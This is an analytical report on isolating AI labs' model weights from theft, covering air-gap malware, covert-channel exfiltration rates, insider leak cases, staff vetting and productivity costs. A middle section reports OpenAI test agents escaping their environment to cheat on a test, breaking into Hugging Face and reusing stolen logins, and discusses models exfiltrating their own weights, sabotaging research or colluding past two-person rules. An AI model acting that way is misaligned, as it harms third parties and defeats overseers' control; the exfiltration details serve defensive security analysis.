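ESET's timeline shows that several malware frameworks ran for many years before anyone exposed them. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their software sends back from customers' machines, and a machine on an isolated network can't send any. Isolation makes an intrusion harder to carry out but also harder for outsiders to discover, so there may be many more frameworks than the 17 known. An AI lab that isolates its network also loses these reports and has to employ people who can find intruders without them.

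In all 17 cases the malware attacked Windows computers. AI developers train and run their models mostly on Linux, so these tools would need major changes to work on the servers that hold the weights. The focus on Windows probably reflects what government offices use more than how safe Linux is. ESET counted only malware that could pass data across the air gap, which excludes implants designed purely to do damage.

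The later cases are similar. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spy group that attacked an embassy in Belarus from August 2019 and a European Union government body from May 2022 to March 2024. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reported that the group stole sensitive information from air-gapped systems at least three times, again using USB drives. Nobody has established which state, if any, the group works for.

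ESET wrote in 2024 that only advanced groups had ever developed frameworks for attacking air-gapped networks, because these attacks take far more resources than attacks on connected networks. The criminals who broke into Fireworks AI with stolen credentials would probably have failed against an isolated network. The main remaining threats to a lab that isolates its weights are attackers in RAND's top two classes and the lab's own staff.

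Isolation also gives the defender a short list of things to watch. More than three-quarters of the frameworks ESET studied relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows automatically running programs from a newly inserted drive. A company can turn off that feature, block USB ports, and scan every drive on a separate machine. It would still be exposed to flaws it doesn't know about, and ESET counted more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files over the preceding decade.

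### Connections that nobody planned

Over several years, it is hard to guarantee that nobody will connect an isolated network to anything. Many of the US government's Secret and Top Secret networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication events occurred on such networks about 300 times a year.

This figure comes from one unnamed person, and RAND does not explain whether it applies to each network or to all of them together. RAND also does not say how long a typical event lasted or how much data could have passed, so a single stray packet might count the same as a cable left in the wrong socket for a weekend. The figure still shows that networks with cleared staff, strict rules and decades of practice connect to the outside by accident, and a young AI company would be unlikely to do better at first.

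An accidental connection at one gigabit a second would need to last only about 33 minutes to leak a 4-bit copy of a one-terabyte model (250 GB). Malware already inside the network could prepare the file, test for a connection every few seconds, and start sending as soon as it found one. A hardware cap on the weight enclave's output would still work if the connection was outside the enclave, but not if a technician connected a laptop directly to a server inside it.

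An attacker may also be able to cause the accident. RAND describes how one could disrupt an important service in the hope that staff hurrying to restore it would plug debugging equipment into a machine that should stay disconnected. RAND's SL5 ban on outside repair devices addresses this danger, but a manager losing millions of dollars an hour will find it hard to follow.

### Sound, radio and power lines

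Data can also leave a disconnected computer without a drive or a cable. Malware can make parts of the machine emit sound or radio waves, or vary the power the machine draws, in a pattern that a nearby receiver can decode. Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University has demonstrated many of these covert channels, and RAND lists several, including ultrasound from a computer's internal speaker and radio signals from its cables and memory.

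These channels are very slow. Based on published rates, the table shows how long five of them would take to send a 250 GB copy of a model or a 256-bit encryption key.

| Channel | Published rate | 250 GB copy | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from a disk cable | 1 bit per second | 63,000 years | 4 minutes |
| Power use, measured at the building's main electrical panel | 10 bits per second | 6,300 years | 26 seconds |
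| Ultrasound from an internal speaker | 20 bits per second | 3,200 years | 13 seconds |
| Radio from memory, in the Wi-Fi band | 100 bits per second | 630 years | 3 seconds |
| Power use, measured on the line feeding the computer | 1,000 bits per second | 63 years | 0.3 seconds |

The slowest method would take about a minute and a half to send a 12-character password (96 bits). The sound and radio signals carried a few metres at most in the experiments, so a receiver would have to be in the same room or just outside it.

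The 63 years in the last row could fall to two and a half if the 100-fold compression that Brown and colleagues reported left a working model, since the file would then be 10 GB. Several machines sending at once could cut this further, and a state may have faster methods than university researchers have published. But the researchers mostly tested single computers in quiet conditions. Thousands of servers in a data centre produce a lot of noise and electrical interference, and the attacker would need to keep a receiver in place undetected throughout. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights this way.

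A stolen key is useful only to a thief who also has the encrypted file. The thief might get that file from an old backup, or from one of the drives that staff would carry between enclaves under the proposal by Thiergart and colleagues. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping keys in hardware security modules, although RAND notes that attackers have also extracted keys from leaking signals.

In those attacks, the eavesdropper may need no malware, only the ordinary emissions that TEMPEST protection is meant to contain. RAND cites a demonstration in which researchers recovered decryption keys from outside a room using $3,000 of equipment. It also cites a 1988 US Navy manual, which warned that foreign governments were continually attacking American communications in this way.

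ESET found no confirmed case of malware using this kind of covert channel in a real attack, though people have alleged a few. RAND's list includes badBIOS, malware that supposedly communicated by sound. A security researcher reported it in 2013, but nobody has independently confirmed the report. ESET therefore advises organisations to defend first against methods spies are known to have used, which means controlling USB drives before addressing radio leaks.

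This is sensible advice for a company with a limited budget, and it weakens the case for building expensive shielding first. The advice has limits at the top level. ESET studied malware, so its findings have little bearing on passive eavesdropping, which leaves no malware to find. Thiergart and colleagues also want shielding against an AI model that sends signals through its own hardware, a threat with no historical record.

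### What happened when the NSA tested Mythos

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. If Mythos had crossed an air gap from the outside, isolation would seem almost useless.

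Warner made the remark on 11 June at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy, while arguing for mandatory testing of AI models before release. The public has only his one-sentence summary of what General Rudd told him. Rudd was not there to confirm it, and the witnesses listed for the committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) came from an industry association and three policy organisations.

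An unnamed US official then gave the Associated Press a more cautious version, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on a testing exercise through Project Glasswing, and the model identified vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The two versions differ a great deal, because finding a flaw is often much quicker than using it to take over a working system. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

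Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, also warned against taking Warner's words literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, Joshi wrote that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats. Straight Arrow describes the test as a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. The NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own classified networks.

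Neither account gives the starting position, which matters most here. If the testers ran Mythos on a machine inside the network, or gave it an ordinary user's login, the test did not cover the air gap, which an outside attacker would still have had to cross. This seems most likely, since a red team with permission has little reason to smuggle a model in, but the agencies have published nothing that would confirm it or rule it out.

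Read this way, the test suggests that some classified systems have many weaknesses behind their outer barrier. Administrators may update an isolated network more slowly because someone has to bring the updates in by hand and because updating may seem less urgent. A lab that isolates its weights would therefore still need zero trust and regular updates inside that network.

AI could also remove one of the handicaps ESET found. Malware on an isolated network has had to follow a fixed plan because its makers couldn't guide it. A program that used an AI model to study the network and choose its next step would need much less guidance. Most isolated offices don't have the chips to run a capable model unnoticed, but an AI lab's isolated network has thousands of them and already runs such models. No such attack has been publicly reported, but a lab building for 2028 or 2029 should assume that an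 intruder could be more flexible than the malware in ESET's study.

### Getting in, doing damage and getting terabytes out

Once an attacker is inside, isolation hinders sabotage less than any other task, as Stuxnet showed. An AI lab constantly takes in data and software, which gives a state more chances to deliver an attack than it had at Natanz. Carefully checking whatever enters and keeping secure backups of the weights would protect against sabotage better than removing the last outgoing link.

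Attackers need a way in and a way out to steal documents from an isolated network, but the way out doesn't need to carry much data. GoldenJackal and the groups in ESET's study used drives that staff were already carrying back and forth. Training code and research plans are similar in size to the files they stole, so an AI lab should expect that a capable state could steal some of these from an isolated network if drives regularly go in and out.

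A full set of weights is far harder to move in the same way. If malware could hide 1 GB on an employee's drive each time it left the building, a 250 GB copy would take 250 trips, or about a year of working days, and the malware would have to go unnoticed each time. A 10 GB copy would take ten trips. An accomplice with a large empty drive could take either copy out in one trip, and the largest known losses from classified networks came from cleared staff who copied files. No public case shows malware alone taking hundreds of gigabytes out of an isolated network, but several of these operations stayed hidden for years, so one may have happened without becoming known.

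A lab can make even the slow version of the attack much harder by never letting a drive that has been inside return to a connected computer. New data would come in on drives that stay inside until staff destroy them, and results would leave over a separate capped link or on paper. The USB attacks in ESET's study relied on drives returning to connected computers to get stolen files out. Thiergart and colleagues' plan to move data between enclaves on encrypted drives fits this rule if the drives travel only between enclaves. Those drives could still spread malware between enclaves, so the lab would have to check each one on arrival as carefully as a drive from outside.

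## Whether isolation helps against insiders, human and AI

People who work on an isolated network already have access to it, so they don't need to smuggle in malware. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all held US security clearances, worked in guarded facilities on networks separate from the internet, and took secret documents out. The US government didn't stop them, so an AI company has good reason to ask what it would gain from building a SCIF-like facility.

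### Three leaks from guarded rooms

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst who worked in a SCIF on a base near Baghdad. Between late 2009 and the spring of 2010, she copied more than 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and sent them to WikiLeaks. Most of the documents came from the military's Secret-level network. She burned files onto rewritable CDs, labelled at least one "Lady Gaga", and carried them out. The Pentagon had banned USB drives after the Agent.BTZ worm but left the CD burners working. She used a program to download the cables automatically, and nobody was watching for bulk downloads.

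Snowden was an NSA contractor in Hawaii and had worked there as a system administrator. The House intelligence committee said he removed about 1.5 million documents in 2012 and 2013, a figure he disputes. He gathered files with automated software and, by his own account, took them out on memory cards small enough to hide in a Rubik's Cube. An administrator could copy data to such a card alone. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded with a two-person rule for administrators and said the agency would cut their number by about 90 percent.

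Teixeira looked after computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit on Cape Cod. In 2022 and early 2023 he posted classified material on the chat service Discord, at first as typed text and later as photographs of printed documents he had taken home. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence he had no need to read but had not told security officials everything they knew. On the night shift, nobody monitored what staff printed.

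Disconnecting the network did not stop any of these people because none of them used a network to get the documents out of the building. Fairly ordinary controls, such as disabling CD drives, requiring a second administrator, or reviewing printer logs, might have stopped them. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against trusting everyone inside a SCIF than against building one.

They also involved text, which takes up little storage. The Guardian put the diplomatic cables at 1.6 GB, or three CDs. A 250 GB copy of a model would fill about 360 CDs, or more than 80 million printed pages at 3,000 characters a page. But an insider could copy it onto a single memory card if even one port still worked.

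### An engineer at a connected company

According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, Google software engineer Linwei Ding removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, and prosecutors said he uploaded it to his personal Google Cloud account. Uploading it meant he didn't have to carry anything past a guard. According to the indictment, he pasted text from company files into a notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He took trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers, not model weights.

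Google's BeyondCorp checks didn't stop him, since he was a real employee using his own company laptop.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said the evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of economic espionage. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found that nothing presented at the trial tied the people Ding worked with in China to the state.

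The seven trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, as Business Today (2026) reported. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

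By comparison, a court-martial sentenced Manning to 35 years, of which she served seven before President Obama commuted the sentence, and a federal judge sentenced Teixeira to 15. RAND suggests that companies warn staff they will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files. That warning is less of a deterrent if the likely penalty is a year in prison.

On an isolated network, Ding could not have uploaded anything to a personal account. He would have needed a drive, a camera or a lot of paper, and a guard might have searched his bag. He could still have remembered how Google's systems worked, but memory is a much greater risk for research ideas than for weights.

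### How many people should have access

RAND's SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on a machine that limits its output, up to 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 to copy the weights. By comparison, press reports in 2010 estimated that between two and three million people could use the network Manning took the cables from.

Smaller groups are less likely to include a thief. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal for a foreign state. The table shows the chance that a group of a given size includes at least one such person, and the chance that it includes at least two. Two such people could defeat a two-person rule if they worked together.

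| People with access | At least one thief | At least two thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

RAND's experts disagree over whether to cut access to the low tens of people. By these numbers, going from 100 people to 20 reduces the chance of having a thief in the group by almost five times. But a two-person rule that works reduces the risk more, since 100 people with the rule are safer than 20 without it. RAND's proposal to give researchers narrower tools would avoid much of the conflict, because fewer of them would need open access to the weights.

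The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and a state doesn't recruit at random. If only 20 people can copy the weights, a foreign intelligence service will try to find out who they are and then offer them money or threaten their relatives. RAND cites a press report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. A background check can't detect a threat made later. Limiting access to fewer people does make it affordable to protect and support all of them, and at SL5 RAND wants companies to provide personal protection for people who handle sensitive material.

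RAND's other measures against insiders limit what one person can do alone. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, with no emergency bypass. Security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect. The company also gives outside testers real employee logins to see what a dishonest employee could steal. People with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. At SL4, the company also occasionally tests employees' integrity.

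Colleagues can also provide useful warnings. RAND cites a Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Teixeira's supervisors had noticed too, but he kept his access, so the company needs someone with the authority to suspend access quickly.

Isolation makes these rules easier to enforce, since a company can disable the ports, search people at one door and count everything that leaves. On a connected network, it would have to watch every laptop, website and cloud account its staff can reach. But RAND warned that it may become harder over time to be sure that people aren't carrying any digital technology.

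### Five levels of staff vetting

Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every job at an AI company one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Checks, monitoring and obligations become stricter at higher levels.

| Level | Background checks | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
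| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with referees | Also giving notice of travel and accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The same kinds of interviews, with the strictest checks overall | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. The company checks the answers using only sources a private employer may lawfully consult. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Both intervals are more than twice as long as RAND recommends for people with access to weights at SL3. Between screenings, the company monitors how SenL-5 staff use the most sensitive systems.

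Everyone below SenL-5, including technicians from suppliers, needs an escort in the secure rooms, and the company logs what they do. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. A colleague beside him and a required second approval would have made it much harder for Snowden to copy files onto a memory card.

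Thiergart and colleagues consider two-person approval particularly important because private vetting has limits against a sophisticated adversary. An employer can call former managers and check court records, but it can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. Federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether privacy laws in California and Illinois leave room for the monitoring they want. Restrictions in California would be a serious problem because several leading labs are headquartered in San Francisco.

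A lab can't just ask the government to give its staff security clearances. According to a separate RAND report on vetting, applicants must need classified information for official duties and have a government agency as sponsor. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest classified contracts, arrangements to share information with the government, or new legal powers. They left open whether private vetting is enough for SL5.

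Government vetting isn't reliable either. It passed Manning, Snowden and Teixeira. RAND also lists Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US military intelligence, and Robert Hanssen, who sold secrets to Moscow from inside the FBI. Access to government records would help a company reject applicants with known links to a foreign service, but it would help less with employees who change their minds, get into debt or come under pressure years later. So a lab that can't get government help should probably put more of its effort into making sure no single person can take the weights.

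### Researchers who are not US citizens

Normally only US citizens can get a security clearance. The government sometimes gives non-citizens limited access to information up to the Secret level, but not to the material kept in SCIFs. Naturalised citizens can get full clearances, though close relatives abroad may complicate the investigation. The process is slow even for citizens. In late 2024, the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took about eight months on average.

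These rules would affect a large share of AI researchers. Using papers from a leading 2022 conference, the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. This is an imperfect guide to citizenship, since some who studied in China have become Americans and some who studied in the United States are foreign nationals. More recent figures for individual labs would be more useful, but the leading companies don't publish the citizenship of their research staff.

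A private vetting scheme could admit people the government would not clear, which is one of its main attractions for a lab, but checking them as well as other applicants is difficult. An investigator who can visit an applicant's former neighbours in Ohio may get no cooperation in Shanghai, and asking questions there could alert the intelligence service the company is worried about. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-US citizens and foreign offices as an unsolved problem.

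Excluding foreign nationals would be simpler, but a lab would lose many of its best researchers, and US law limits discrimination by citizenship or national origin unless another law or a government contract requires it. Such a rule would have kept out Ding, a Chinese national, but not Manning, Snowden or Teixeira, who were all born in the United States.

### OpenAI's models leave their test environment

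In July 2026 the insiders were AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model. OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal service that could reach the internet.

From 8 July, AI agents running on these models used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) found that they were trying to cheat on the test. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. They also used login details already exposed online to get into four accounts at four other services. They only read data in two of them, and OpenAI saw no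 evidence of wider damage at the four services.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, and found evidence the next day that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs, and as with Teixeira, people who saw warnings let the work continue. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been using the software service since May to leave notes for one another, and had reached the internet through it on 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents crashed the service by overloading it. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw.

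Several security experts concluded that tests like this need a real air gap. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) quoted Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, as saying that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore". Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said companies should definitely consider air-gapping. Both work for firms that sell security services, but the incident supports their point.

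OpenAI drew a narrower conclusion, that blocking direct internet access is insufficient if a model can reach a shared service, cloud system or private link that offers an indirect route. Its controls are now much stricter than before, but they aren't an air gap. OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from indirect routes as well, except for a service that supplies cached internet content for specific tasks. It runs untrusted model code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls.

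An air gap would probably have protected Hugging Face. The agents could still have taken over the software service, but it would have had no outside connection for them to use. OpenAI's internal systems would have remained exposed. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster in the company's research environment and then changed its cloud network, potentially exposing some internal systems to the internet. A model with enough access can undo isolation that depends on software settings, but it can't connect a missing cable without help from a person or a robot.

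### Isolation against a model's own developer

Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to cover models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of the company. They expect the defences to overlap substantially with those against states, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for such models.

The overlap is greatest when a model tries to steal its own weights. Unlike a person, who can pocket a drive, a model has to send the weights over some connection or persuade someone to carry them. With no outside network and a strict hardware cap on data leaving the enclave, sending them out would take the model months or years, as it would a hacker. If the model persuades one employee to help, that employee still has to get past the disabled ports, a second person and a search at the door. Against a model, these physical controls matter more than the walls and guards, which were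 designed to keep people out.

Other parts of the defence work poorly for models. A company can't run the usual background checks on a model, and one that behaves well in tests may behave differently when it has more freedom. The company also can't limit AI insiders to 20 if thousands of copies do its research. The two-person rule becomes unreliable if an AI gives the second approval, because two copies of the same model may share the same fault or cooperate. OpenAI's agents passed login details to one another across separate tests without being asked. A lab could require a human to give the second approval for anything that touches the weights, but if AI writes code much faster than people can read it, managers will want to relax that rule.

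Monitoring can catch some of what isolation misses. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This kind of monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what they intend to do. The agents in the July incident stated their intentions very openly in their reasoning, even when trying to deceive the software that graded them.

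Sabotage is the hardest case because the lab wants the model's work to leave the enclave. A model could write an unproductive research plan, or hide a flaw in the code for training its successor, and send either over the capped link with permission. Catching this would require someone to check the work itself, and an air gap doesn't make that easier.

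## What isolation costs in research speed and staff

Rules that make theft harder also slow down honest employees, but no lab appears to have published a measurement of how much. Aschenbrenner's 10 percent figure was just an example, and RAND says only that SL4 needs "significantly more compromises on productivity" than the levels below it. Anthropic was still testing the effect on its own prototype in October 2026. The rest of the evidence comes from intelligence agencies, nuclear weapons laboratories and the opinions of people who have worked under similar rules.

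### How the working day changes

At an ordinary lab, a researcher might in a single morning read a new paper online, install a software library, ask an AI coding assistant to adapt it and start an experiment. On an isolated network, the paper and the library have to pass screening first, and the assistant works only if someone has installed it on that network.

| Change | Main cause |
|---|---|
| No web search, online manuals or AI tools that run on another company's servers | Disconnected network |
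| Software updates and new datasets wait for screening | Disconnected network |
| Large results leave slowly or need approval | Output cap and review rules |
| Nobody can run untested code next to the weights | Software rules in the weight enclave |
| No phones or wireless devices, and usually no windows | Building rules |
| Escorts for most people, and nobody works alone | Staff and building rules |
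| No working from home | Both, since every terminal on the network must be in a secure room |

In the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, screening covers everything a model might read, including code, configuration files and test questions. RAND's SL5 would also limit software to what the company writes itself or gets from an extremely reliable supplier. AI researchers use many free packages, some of them maintained by volunteers. A lab could write its own replacements, but new tools with few users tend to contain undiscovered flaws.

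The building rules are easier to relax. Thiergart and colleagues allow the same building to contain rooms with no path to the protected network, so a company could keep ordinary computers and phones in a room down the corridor. Ten five-minute trips there would take up about a tenth of a researcher's eight-hour day. Offline copies of manuals and an in-house AI model that answers questions would make many of those trips unnecessary. A developer who worked on an air-gapped network for about six years described it as annoying but doable.

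### Evidence from SCIFs and weapons laboratories

INSA's *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023), a paper from an association of intelligence contractors and officials, notes that none of the many studies of remote work focused on cleared intelligence staff. It says productivity and morale rose when some of these staff worked outside SCIFs during the pandemic, but gives no figures. MITRE's *The Future of the IC Workplace* (2021) also expects home working to raise productivity and lower building costs, but it did not measure these effects. Both papers are about work that can be unclassified, which would not include experiments on a covered model.

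INSA complains that research staff in SCIFs constantly need to move data from unclassified to secure networks, and that the obstacles vary from one agency or company to the next. This complaint applies directly to AI labs. INSA also describes confusing rules for medical devices, which can make it very hard for someone with a pacemaker or hearing aid to work in a SCIF.

In June 2000, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, learned that two hard drives with sensitive nuclear information were missing. Searchers found them behind a photocopier about two weeks later. Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed the episode for the government in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* and reported a "devastating effect" on morale and productivity. They warned that perfect security is useless if a laboratory can no longer produce anything worth protecting.

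The damage at Los Alamos can't be used to estimate how much an isolated network would slow down an AI company. According to a summary by the American Institute of Physics, Baker and Hamilton attributed the damage to a combination of the hard-drive episode, a recent fire, and the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist accused of giving nuclear information to China. The laboratory had worked under strict secrecy since the 1940s, and Baker and Hamilton thought its managers had generally handled the tension between science and security well for decades. They wanted to end a "zero tolerance" policy that made employees afraid to report mistakes.

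John Hamre, who led a later commission on the laboratories, thought badly designed rules did much of the harm. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that the Energy Department had imposed new measures on all its laboratories, including those that did no classified work. Scientists came to see the rules as a way to demonstrate compliance, and security staff stopped trusting the scientists. Hamre wanted strong protection for a few sensitive "islands" in an "ocean" of ordinary research, which is close to the argument for tiered isolation.

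False alarms can also stop research. Los Alamos halted work across the laboratory in July 2004 after a safety violation and an apparent security breach, according to Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004). The laboratory fired four people and punished eight. The Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005) reports that investigators later concluded the two computer disks reported missing had never existed, although someone had recorded bar codes for them. An AI lab that tracks every drive will make similar mistakes, so it should decide in advance how much work to stop while it investigates.

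Some security staff think the conflict is avoidable. Two years before the shutdown, Government Executive's *Nuclear lab balances security and worker productivity* (2002) reported that Chris Kemper, a Los Alamos computing manager, had told a conference that the laboratory's goal was to make secure work "easy and natural".

### Hiring people and waiting for clearances

One SCIF manager told INSA that it is very hard to hire people who could work from home elsewhere for much more money and with no restrictions on their private lives. INSA suggests a bonus of about 25 percent for staff who spend at least three-quarters of the month in a SCIF. A leading AI company could probably afford that for a few hundred researchers, since its computers cost far more. But its researchers could also work for many other employers. A commenter on *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*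 described lab employees threatening to join a competitor if security measures they didn't understand got in their way.

The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) reported that more people were turning down jobs at Los Alamos and that many of its computer scientists were leaving. Better private-sector pay drew the computer scientists away, so security was at most part of the reason they left.

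If a lab's staff needed government clearances, new hires would also have to wait for them. In 2026 an initial Top Secret clearance for a defence contractor's employee took 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the final decision 126. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average of 9 to 12 months for jobs at the intelligence agencies, and warns that already having a clearance may not shorten the process.

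Older figures for clearance times can mislead because they often left out the slowest tenth of cases. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that much of the data reported from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. On the old measure, investigations for high-risk posts, including those that need Top Secret clearance, fell from 157 days to 60, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). But pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the middle of the year. The council also estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start work on a preliminary decision, but the estimate relies on incomplete agency data and includes many jobs far less sensitive than work in a SCIF.

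A 243-day wait is longer than the six months in which the SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to activate SL5, so a lab that wanted cleared staff would have to start clearing them before it decided to activate. A private vetting scheme might be faster, but there is no public record of how long such deep checks would take for a whole research staff.

### Safety research would slow down too

Some people who work on AI safety think that security strong enough to stop a state would slow safety research at least as much as it would slow work on making models more capable. Nobody has a general theory for predicting how a very capable model will behave, so much safety research at AI companies consists of testing the strongest model available. Researchers try different kinds of safety training on it, or look for ways it could get past the systems that monitor it. This work goes fastest when many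 people can run many kinds of experiments, but a lab that fears theft has to limit both who can run experiments and which kinds they can run.

The enclave's coding ban would probably do the most harm to research on what happens inside a model. That research also produces large amounts of data, some of which could reveal the weights. Safety researchers would also wait for approvals, see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. By contrast, someone trying to make models more capable can often test an idea on a small model and needs only a few scores to judge it.

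The size of the difference is a matter of opinion. A lab could do some safety research on weaker models outside the enclave, though the results may not carry over to the strongest one. Isolation also gives researchers a safer place for dangerous tests, as OpenAI's incident in July 2026 showed. People who make this argument don't necessarily oppose strict security, and may think slower research is a small sacrifice to keep others from obtaining dangerous models.

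Suppose isolation makes safety research 30 percent slower but preserves an 18-month lead. If the lab spends that lead on safety, it gets about 12 and a half months' worth of research done, measured at the old speed. If a theft cut the lead to two months, the lab would get at most two months' worth done. But isolation could make things worse if the lab keeps racing, because its safety research would then fall further behind its models. The lab could reduce that danger by giving safety researchers priority for enclave time and for some of the jobs with direct access to the weights.

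### The lab that isolates alone

A lab that isolates its weights while its competitors don't will lose ground to them. If it is three months ahead and isolation slows it by 20 percent, a rival working at the lab's former pace catches up in 15 months. With a 10 percent slowdown this takes 30 months, and with a 50 percent slowdown it takes six. The lab may also lose staff and revenue, which would slow it further. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not committing to SL4 unilaterally.

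Supporters of isolation usually reply that speed is worth little if a foreign state can steal the result. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, put the American lead over China at about six months. If every American lab slowed down by 10 percent for a year, the country would lose 1.2 months of that lead. A theft at the wrong moment could erase all of it. Judged by the lead alone, isolation that caused a 10 percent slowdown would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. With a 20 percent slowdown, it would have to lower the chance by more than 40 points. The case for isolation is stronger once the harm a thief could do with the model is included. However, the calculation also assumes that the thief has enough chips to use the model fully, and the case is weaker if that is wrong.

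Dean reports a strong consensus among anonymously polled security professionals that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. They were at workshops on AI security, so they were probably more worried than most. If they are right, isolation that works could be worth a fairly large loss of research speed and staff.

This reply is more convincing for a country than for a company. If China steals a model from one American lab, the lab's American competitors don't get it, and the lab may keep its customers. But if the lab slows down to prevent the theft, those competitors overtake it. The company bears most of the burden of isolation, while everyone else gets much of the benefit.

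Common rules for every leading American lab would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of isolation, as Aschenbrenner argued, because employees who disliked the rules would find the same ones at other leading labs. Rivals abroad could still gain, and small companies exempt from the rules might attract some of the researchers. Research would also still be slower. If other countries can build similar models within a year without stealing anything, isolation only delays them, and the delay helps only if someone uses it well.

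### Preparing early

In an essay for IFP, RAND's Sella Nevo argued that a country can develop the tools for SL5 without using them all immediately, and that having the option doesn't by itself slow AI progress. Preparing early also gives engineers time to learn which rules are unbearable. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* describes a lab testing a secure way to access weights. The engineers complain that it is too slow and return to their old methods while the security team improves it. In an emergency, they would have to use the first version. A lab that starts early could also allow home working for now while it tries out secure offices near where its staff live, whereas one that waits will probably just ban working from home.

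Dean estimated that moving weights from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months even as a top-priority government effort. If preparation cuts this to the Task Force's six months, the lab avoids half a year of either weak security or halted work. Los Alamos also supports starting early, because officials imposed many of the worst rules there just after a scandal. But AI is changing how researchers work so quickly that a secure system designed around today's habits may be out of date by the time the lab needs it.

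### When AI does the research

Automated AI research could reduce how much isolation slows research and drives away staff. Phone bans and windowless offices can lead people to resign, but they don't affect models. An AI company can also run its own models inside the isolated network, so it needs outside coding tools less than other isolated employers do. Automation could reduce the number of people who have to work under the strictest rules. Dean expected it to let the leading American company cut the number of people with access to its most valuable recent research from about 2,000 to 200, and then to about 100.

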